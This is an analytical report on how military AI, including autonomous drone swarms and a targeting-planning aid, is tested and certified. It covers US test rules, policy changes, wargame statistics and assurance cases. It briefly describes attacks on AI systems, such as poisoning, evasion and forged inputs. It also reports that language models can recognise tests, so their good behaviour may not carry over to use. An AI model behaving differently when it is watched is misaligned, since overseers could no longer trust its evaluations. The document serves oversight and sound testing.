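The planning software does not go through this review, even though it may have more influence than the drones on who gets killed. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that people read it as covering only the object that flies or explodes. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike could also "select and engage targets", so they want the definition to cover it explicitly.

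Their change would apply to software that sends orders straight to the drones, but not to the brigade's planning software as long as an officer approves each strike. Any approval would count as human intervention under the definition, even if the officer approved the target because "the machine said it was okay", as the War College player put it.

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This appears to be the strike in the city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Neither account establishes that AI software selected the school. But testing the missile could not have revealed the outdated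 data; testers would have had to examine the targeting data and the people and software that relied on them.

NOTUS also relays reports that Anthropic's Claude model helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many staffs presumably worked in parallel, but even ten of them would have averaged less than 15 minutes per attack.

### What the test manual requires

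The most detailed public US rules for testing military AI systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests. Test agencies and programme managers must follow the manual, but the department's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing are only advice.

The manual requires testers to measure the human-machine team as well as the machine. They record how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also test whether users can predict its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These rules did not apply to the Air Force's DASH experiments, which were not operational tests. A test that followed them could have measured how many bad plans the battle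 managers caught, a figure missing from the DASH results.

The developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers to check the finished model. The testers keep a fourth set hidden from the developers. It must include examples unlike those in the training data and allow for false or garbled inputs. For the swarm, it might contain tanks under netting, burnt-out tanks and a combine harvester at dusk. Without a hidden set, a model can score well because its developers have fitted it to the test data, perhaps unintentionally.

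Live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see what survives. For AI, it must also include poisoned data, attempts to extract information from the model, and "evasion", which means deceiving the system into making errors. The Marines who hid in a cardboard box were practising evasion. Testing against these attacks is at least as important for the planning software as for the swarm.

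The manual is less specific about degraded conditions. Testers must combine live equipment with simulation so that they can explore failures and "degraded states" safely, but no clause prescribes a test for a lost link or for orders that change while the link is down. The manual also sets no pass mark or minimum number of runs. Each programme settles these in its own test plan, which makes sense for equipment as different as a drone boat and a planning tool but also means that two similar swarms could face very different tests.

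Before simulation results can be used as evidence, testers must show that the simulation represents the system and its surroundings faithfully enough, and an official must accredit it for the intended purpose. The results then complement live data, particularly for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage.

Exercises have no formal standing of their own. Under the manual, testers should use all relevant data, and its examples are five kinds of formal test, ranging from contractor testing to live-fire testing. An exercise could still contribute if a test agency planned the data collection and recorded which software version the system was running, but a successful demonstration for senior officers does not count by itself.

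The rules on updates address a problem that older weapons rarely had. If an operational test takes three months and the maker updates the software every month, the final report describes a version that is three updates old. Programme managers therefore have to define beforehand what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Test agencies must automate their tests as far as possible, which makes them cheaper to repeat, and support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one does not work as intended. They also have to record whether a model was still learning during the test, because a drone may then behave differently on the last day than it did on the first.

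As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, the category that includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It would therefore exclude the brigade's planning software if that is built on a language model, and its swarm if that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning. Yet the manual's list of problems that test plans must consider includes hallucinations, a typical fault of language models. The Pentagon planned to extend the manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning once test procedures for them had matured.

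The Pentagon's general rules for operational tests still apply to both systems. But the manual's detailed instructions cover older methods, so testers of a language model have to work out the equivalents themselves, such as how to keep test questions hidden from a model that may have been trained on much of the internet.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work duplicated what others did. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

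The services' own agencies still run operational tests, but these cuts leave fewer outsiders to read a test plan and object if, for example, it includes no jamming. That loss matters because the manual leaves the number of runs and the pass mark to each programme.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

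Those principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring. Ten answers are also too few to estimate the share across 300 projects with any precision. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

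### New uses, and a directive that has not appeared

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to strike, but didn't publish it. The document, which Bloomberg reviewed, says a human currently initiates actions, according to NDTV, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

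A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the new passages concern the future. Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz has pointed out that the directive's 2023 text contains no such requirement.

When doctrine changes how a system is used, the system needs approval for the new use. Suppose the brigade's planning software has passed its tests only as an adviser to an officer who starts every strike. If new doctrine let the software start strikes while the officer watched, testers would need to run the human part of the test again, even if the code hadn't changed. The officer would have less time and a different screen, and would be looking for reasons to stop an attack instead of reasons to begin one.

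A Joint Staff spokesperson said the new doctrine drew on exercises and wargames, among other sources. These events can therefore influence how the armed forces plan to use AI without meeting any of the manual's standards for test evidence.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days later, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so there was no new text on testing to compare with the old one. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Otherwise the 2023 version remains in force.

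The memorandum gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which they may later publish. It also called for a roadmap that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers considerably, because a supplier can replace a commercial language model overnight, and earlier test results may then describe a model no longer in use.

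The memorandum also makes it harder for suppliers to act as a check. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Liang recounts that Anthropic had earlier refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company. Suppliers' conditions provided one more chance for somebody to refuse, although they do not replace testing and many people would not want a company to decide what an army may do.

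Congress may write the review by senior officials into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would do this and require weapons to record how they selected their targets. Liang adds that it would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The three drone boat accidents of 2025 would belong in that repository. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

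Neither version is law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the Senate had not taken up its bill by mid-November. Both versions expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text first.

### Project Agincourt

Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. In October the project said that competitions, exercises and performance in combat would decide which systems grow. Every step in the table remains, but a company whose drone wins a competition will get orders and money before the formal test report arrives. By then the army may also have trained hundreds of operators on the drone, which would make it hard for a test office to reject it.

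The project may also change who does the testing. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a National Law Review summary for contractors, names the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment.

When one task force handles both testing and deployment, soldiers can quickly report faults to the people who run the programme. The danger is that the people who decide whether a drone is ready will also answer for how many drones reach the troops. Users aren't necessarily lenient, as four sailors showed when they warned in writing that the drone boats could kill someone. Their report is a good reason to include users in testing and to require someone outside the programme to read what they write.

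*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the project's first deadlines, which include issuing guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consulting Congress by the end of the month about powers to buy equipment, and nominating a commander by 7 January 2027. None of the listed deadlines concerns testing, though the guidance may cover it.

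### Britain and the talks in Geneva

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence and requires more scrutiny for riskier systems. It would cover the brigade's planning software, which the main US policy on autonomy excludes. Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons separately, as a treaty obligation.

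Setting test requirements according to risk seems the better starting point, because it doesn't exempt systems that only support an attack. How well this works depends on who rates the risk. If a project team can describe a targeting aid as a tool for sorting documents, the aid may be fielded after little more than paperwork.

International law doesn't yet add a step specific to autonomous weapons. The text that states agreed in September 2026 is not binding. In November the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, after some rejected the word "negotiate". Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, adds that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. The United States had wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Whether or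 not the instrument is binding, it would again not cover software that only recommends a target, because the talks concern weapons that attack without a human making the final decision.

### What delay costs, and what speed costs

A base under drone attack can lose people while a better defence awaits approval. Hegseth made this argument official policy for counter-drone equipment in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent,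 2026) reports that he reissued the guidance as a "corrected copy" in November.

Whether to install a new defence before testing is finished depends partly on how likely it is to have a deadly fault. Suppose, hypothetically, that drones kill two soldiers a month at the base and the defence would prevent those deaths. Six soldiers would then die during three more months of testing. Suppose also that the defence may have a fault that would kill 20 people, for example by shooting down a medical helicopter, and that the tests would certainly find it. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, testing would prevent two deaths on average, so the base should install the defence now. If the chance is 50%, testing would prevent ten, so the base should wait. At 30%, testing would prevent six deaths on average, as many as the delay would allow.

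Before any testing, nobody knows whether the chance of a serious fault is nearer 10% or 50%. The first few days of tests are far more useful than the last few because they show whether the rest are necessary. This supports Hegseth's interim approvals, if the early tests include the conditions most likely to expose such a fault. Three days of flights in clear weather with no jamming would lower the estimate without much justification.

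The argument is strongest for defences like this one, because they mostly destroy machines, an operator is usually watching, and the soldiers who would suffer from a delay would also be the ones standing next to the equipment. It is weaker for the swarm. If the brigade gets its drones early, its own soldiers gain most of the benefit, but much of the risk falls on people in the village, who have no part in the decision.

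Bondar and Mande make a broader case for speed. They argue that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual machines, though Russia has come closest, so its lead may be smaller than their argument suggests. They want the United States to try out autonomy in its own exercises now, which would produce evidence sooner without requiring anyone to approve a weapon for war on less evidence.

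Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less concerned about revising Directive 3000.09 because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to reject a drone that crashes or turns back towards them, but they have much less chance to notice that planning software names the wrong building for one in every 200 targets, and they may like the software very much because it is fast.

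Hegseth's memo also tells officials to reuse test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This avoids needless repetition, but the same threat can appear in different surroundings, and passing a test in a desert is not evidence that a drone will work in Alaska in January. The memo lets the services repeat a safety review only when a material change creates new risk, so they could repeat one after a change of climate or a software update only if officials counted that change as material.

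Interim approval could satisfy both sides of this dispute if it had an expiry date and someone collected data on the system's performance in the meantime. The memo allows time-limited approvals. Data collection is less certain, judging by the answers on monitoring in GAO's survey.

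## How much can games and exercises prove, and what must be added for certification?

Suppose the brigade's swarm flies ten runs in an exercise, each with a real chance to break an autonomy limit, and never breaks one. The official who has to approve the swarm needs to know how often it might still break one in service.

### What a clean record rules out

If the swarm breaks a limit in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. A swarm that broke a limit half the time would have only a 0.1% chance of completing ten clean runs, so the official can rule out a rate that high. At a rate of 26%, the chance of ten clean runs is 5%. Testers usually set this chance to 5%, solve for p, and report the result, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as the 95% upper bound on the violation rate.

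| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the figures for 29, 299 and 2,995 runs. For about 30 runs or more, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the risk of complications that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't prove the risk is zero.

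A bound of 6% means that a swarm with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of breaking a limit during the 48 runs. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 6%.

Ruling out a violation rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. A swarm with a true rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still have about a one in four chance of at least one violation in those runs. After a single violation, testers would need about 4,740 runs in all to support the same bound. If engineers repaired the fault, the earlier runs would be evidence about the old software, and a strict tester would start counting again.

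A rate of one violation in 1,000 missions may also be too high. A brigade that flew 500 missions at that rate would have a 39% chance of at least one violation.

Tests of language models are much cheaper than drone flights, but many are still too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a harmful answer rate of one in 1,000. A model with that rate would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts.

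### Why 48 runs can be worth only six

The formula assumes that each run is independent of the others. Runs in an exercise may not be, because the same crew may fly the same software over the same range all day, in the same weather, against an enemy who repeats the same tactic.

Suppose testers fly eight runs a day for six days. If the swarm's behaviour depends mostly on something that stays fixed for the day, such as the settings a technician loads in the morning, the last seven runs of each day add little information. In the extreme case, the 48 runs provide only as much information as six independent runs, and the bound rises from 6% to 39%. For milder cases, a common rule of thumb is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 48 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent runs,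 and the bound is about 24%.

The runs also depend on one another because people learn from them. A crew that sees the drones hesitate near a wood on Monday will keep them away from woods on Tuesday. The results for the rest of the week then look better, although the software hasn't changed.

Independent runs would still be evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. If testers use jamming in 150 of 3,000 runs and no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% overall but 2% for jammed runs. *R-BED* requires the trials to come from the "operating distribution", the mix of conditions that the system will meet in use, but nobody knows that mix for a war that hasn't started. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

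Testers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 1,000 runs produce five such kinds, roughly five in every 1,000 future runs will bring a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adds an upper bound that stays valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they stop. The method was tested on 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the right answer could be calculated. That check isn't possible in the field, and the estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones.

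### Errors that repetition can't remove

League and Dawson, the Livermore analysts who studied escalation by AI players, also criticise analytic wargames, which are designed like experiments to test a hypothesis. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, allow for bias or include enough control games. They accept that players and money are scarce, but point out that researchers in other sciences would not accept such small and uncontrolled samples.

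AI players could solve the small-sample problem by completing hundreds of games in hours. But every game would still share the model's biases, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale.

Adjudication can also bias a game's results. RAND's tactical game gave its autonomous vehicles their abilities by assumption, so replaying it would have made the results more precise without testing that assumption. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's wargaming, describes a game whose organisers couldn't properly adjudicate the players' moves because they didn't know about certain underwater capabilities. Replaying it with the same organisers would have repeated the mistake.

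Players also know they are in a game. A commander who knows an exercise ends on Friday can fire his last missiles on Thursday, and an operator who knows nobody will die may approve a doubtful target to avoid delaying the exercise. Recent language models can also show signs of recognising tests, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

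The choice of scenario can decide the result before play begins. Officials, research centres and contractors told GAO that wargames can be designed in ways that lead to a foregone conclusion. After one game run by an aerospace contractor, a military command wondered whether the company was using the game to promote systems it sold. Government organisers also have reasons to avoid embarrassing a sponsor. Staff at the Naval War College told GAO that they could resist such pressure because they don't report to their sponsors.

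A sponsor can get a flattering result without cheating, by choosing an easy scenario. If the swarm's sponsor chooses an empty desert, even 3,000 runs there won't test whether the drones would endanger a village. Instead, an independent office could write a long list of scenarios and draw some at random shortly before the test.

Secrecy can make both games and tests less reliable. GAO heard that organisers without access to classified data produced less realistic games, and that players drew flawed conclusions from them. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that companies may withhold their training data from the Pentagon. Testers then can't tell whether that data included their test cases.

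Secrecy also hides failures. Suppose seven offices each fly ten independent runs with a swarm that has a one-in-five chance of breaking a limit on each run. The chance that at least one office sees no violations is about 55%. If only that office circulates its report, its readers will greatly overestimate the swarm's reliability. GAO found that the Pentagon's central wargame repository was incomplete, that most organisations were not required to contribute, and that some officials didn't know it existed. It recommended common rules for reporting and sharing wargame data. In December 2025, GAO still listed that recommendation as open, along with six of its nine other recommendations.

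Pentagon officials told GAO that wargames are not predictive and that a single game should never justify a major decision. In a 2021 instruction that GAO quotes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a stronger claim, that wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". A series of games might provide that basis if other methods confirmed its results, but the officials were right about single games.

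### What one failure can prove

A fault that appears in 10% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 independent runs. An exercise far too small to prove that the swarm is safe can therefore still have an excellent chance of exposing a common fault.

One confirmed violation refutes the claim that the swarm never breaks a limit, however many clean runs came before it, but it doesn't refute the claim that violations are rare. The violation must come from the real software rather than from an umpire's die roll.

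An opponent who is free to choose tactics is more likely to expose a system's weak points by attacking them directly, as the Marines with the cardboard box did. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned against rushing untested systems into the field because "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. A weakness does less harm when an opponent finds it in an exercise than in combat.

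Wargames can also reveal gaps in the requirements before anyone has written the software. Suppose a facilitator tells the brigade staff that their planning aid has lost its data and will not suggest targets. The staff phone a neighbouring headquarters, get an old target list and use that. The game shows that somebody must decide what the staff should do when the aid gives no answer, a problem that no test of the aid would have revealed. Games can also reveal misuse, as when the War College team trusted a plan that ignored its resources. The Air Force's DASH experiments exposed a flaw in one vendor's algorithm.

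People can check these discoveries afterwards, so no one has to trust the game's outcome. In 2022 GAO observed a Navy wargame about supplying forces during a Pacific conflict. The Navy concluded that many of the investments that gave commanders the most flexibility were relatively cheap. Analysts can test that conclusion with cost figures and shipping data.

Organisers still need a good record of what happened. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* quotes Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She said participants can take different lessons from the same game, and advised pairing its results with other research.

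### An assurance case for a planning aid

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Pentagon programme could build one. The case's main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Developers divide this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence each one needs and who will judge it. They then test and repair the system until the reviewers accept the case, and keep checking the system after it is fielded.

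Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate reviews can miss a danger that neither covers. Security testers might check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and neither group would notice that a doctored image could make the robot swerve into someone.

Suppose the maker of the brigade's planning aid claims that "this aid never proposes a protected site as a target when its data feed is degraded". Testers can't yet test that claim, because four of its terms need definitions:

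- A protected site is any place on the commander's no-strike list, plus any hospital, school or place of worship that a panel of officers and lawyers identifies in the test area.
- The aid proposes a site if the site appears anywhere in its output, even in tenth place.
- A feed is degraded if reports arrive late, go missing, contradict one another or come from an enemy.
- "Never" means in fewer than one in 1,000 requests made with a degraded feed and a protected site nearby, with 95% confidence.

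CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends this kind of translation from broad principles into measurable quantities. The last definition is weaker than the maker's promise, but Kapusta and colleagues accept that nobody can show a system to be entirely free of risk.

The case also needs a claim about usefulness, because an aid that never proposed anything would otherwise pass. The brigade might require the aid to find at least 80% of the valid targets that experienced officers find with the same poor data.

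The word "never" can stay in the part of the claim that covers sites on the loaded list. Engineers could add a simple filter that deletes any proposal within 300 metres of a listed site, then check the filter with formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves for every possible input. The Department of Defense (2025) includes these methods in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. It is far easier to prove how a short filter behaves than how a large language model does. The proof would cover every site on the list, as long as the coordinates were right. Testing would still have to cover the sites that aren't on it.

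| Evidence | What it adds | What it can't show | What would force a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Missing requirements and ways that staff misuse the aid | How often the aid errs | A new role for the aid or its users |
| Simulation at scale | An upper bound on the error rate, from thousands of requests to the real software | Whether real feeds fail in the simulated ways | Any change to the model, the filter or the data format |
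| Red team | Attacks that work, such as forged reports of rockets inside a clinic | That no other attack works | A new model, data source or enemy method |
| Live exercise | How real radios, real feeds and tired staff behave | Rare errors | New communications equipment or a new region |
| Monitoring in service | Errors and near misses in actual use | Errors that nobody looks for | A protected site in the output, or a kind of failure absent from the tests |

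The simulation has to test each kind of degradation separately. If 3,000 clean cases are split equally among late, missing and false reports, the bound for each kind rises to 0.3%. Getting each bound below 0.1% takes about 9,000 clean cases in total. At one minute per case, 100 computers would finish them in an hour and a half.

Monitoring can collect cases just as quickly. If the staff make 200 such requests a day, the aid will handle 3,000 in 15 days. These count as clean only if somebody checks each output for protected sites, because a lack of complaints may mean that nobody noticed. The agreed standard is also weak. At 200 requests a day, an aid that only just met it would propose a protected site about once every five days. The brigade should either demand a lower rate or show that officers reliably catch such proposals. It could also run the aid alongside the staff for the first few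 weeks without letting them act on its output.

### Adding simulated runs to live ones

Testers can combine simulated and live results in one calculation if they give the simulated ones less weight. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes Bayesian methods for pooling results from contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire tests, and from simulation. The Pentagon's operational test office sponsored the work, partly to speed up testing.

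Suppose the aid has no failures in 10,000 simulated cases and 100 live ones. If each simulated case counts as a twentieth of a live case, the total is equivalent to 600 live cases, and the upper bound is 0.5%. If each counts as a hundredth, the total is 200 and the bound is 1.5%. If the simulated cases count for nothing, only the 100 live cases remain and the bound is 3%.

The result depends mostly on how much testers discount the simulated cases. They can choose a better discount by replaying the live cases in the simulator and seeing how often the aid gives the same answer. If the aid behaves differently when a real radio drops every third message than it does in the simulation, the simulated cases should count for little.

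CNAS recommends that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. But any flaw in the common simulator would affect every assurance case that relied on it, so at least one live test should look for conditions the simulator models incorrectly.

CNAS also warns that technical metrics may not reflect performance in operations. An aid that identifies 99% of buildings correctly may still misidentify many clinics, because wartime clinics often occupy buildings that don't look like clinics.

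### When to test again

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when people discover a risk they hadn't anticipated. It is hard to decide which changes are major, because even a seemingly small one, such as retraining a model on a few hundred new images, can alter answers that have nothing to do with those images. A developer in a hurry will also be tempted to call most changes minor.

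For the planning aid, the simplest rule is to repeat all 9,000 simulated cases after every software change, since that takes only an hour and a half. Testers should add new cases each time and keep them hidden from the developers. They should also ask each question several times, since a single changed answer may have nothing to do with the update.

Live exercises are too rare to repeat for every version of a system, but testers can record the live data feed, including its gaps and errors, and replay it to each new version. Replay preserves much of the realism, but it can't show how the staff would have reacted if the system had given different answers. A version that changes what users see therefore needs to be tested with new users.

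Testers can respond to a change only if they know about it. CNAS warns of "hidden AI", components that use AI without the knowledge of users or testers, and wants contracts to require disclosure. The planning aid might, for example, rely on a subcontractor's mapping service that uses AI to label buildings. An update to that service could relabel a school as a warehouse without any change to the aid's own code. Vendors could likewise update a commercial language model in the middle of a study. League and Dawson suggest keeping local copies to prevent this, although it may mean giving up the newest versions.

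Changes outside the aid can matter just as much. CNAS (2025) describes interactions between systems in the same environment as a challenge separate from the peculiarities of each system. If a second aid starts to write summaries that the first one reads, the first may treat the second's guesses as new reports. This could happen even if both aids had passed their own tests, just as two drone boats can collide while each follows a reasonable rule.

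The approval should specify what the brigade does between a change and the new test. It could go back to the last approved version or require a second officer to check every proposed target. Without such a rule, commanders would have to choose between losing the aid in the middle of an operation and using an untested version.

### Where the case stays weak

The no-strike list is the most obvious weak point. The proof about the filter doesn't cover a clinic that opened last week and isn't on the list. Outdated data reportedly led to the American strike on an Iranian girls' school, and an aid could make the same mistake even if it applied its list perfectly. Software tests can't show how well people maintain the list, so the case also needs evidence such as how long they take to add a new site.

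Forged reports, like spoofed navigation signals, can look normal. An enemy may use forgeries that the red team didn't think of and therefore couldn't test.

Adding a second safeguard may help less than it seems to. Suppose the planning model proposes an unlisted protected site in 2% of degraded requests, and a separate image checker fails in 1% of them. If the failures are independent, both will occur in 0.02% of requests, or one in 5,000, which is well below the permitted rate. But if both programs rely on the same old satellite picture, they could fail together in up to 1% of requests, ten times the permitted rate. *R-BED* uses this upper limit, the smaller of the two failure rates, unless there is evidence of independence. Testers can get that evidence only by running the two programs together on the same bad data.

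If a claim applies only "within its defined scope", the aid's maker can easily rescue it from failure by narrowing the scope. For example, if the aid fails when reports are more than an hour late, the maker can restrict the scope to reports less than an hour late. That is honest if the aid switches itself off when reports are later than that. If it keeps making suggestions, the new wording does not prevent the failure.

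Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each programme and have the developers set up the procedure others use to judge the assurance case. They also acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework. They offer no evidence that systems with an assurance case have fewer accidents. An assurance case can still make bad assumptions easier to find, but its writers usually want the system approved and may not look very hard. Someone outside the programme should write the opposing case, with access to the same logs and enough money for a few hundred extra runs.
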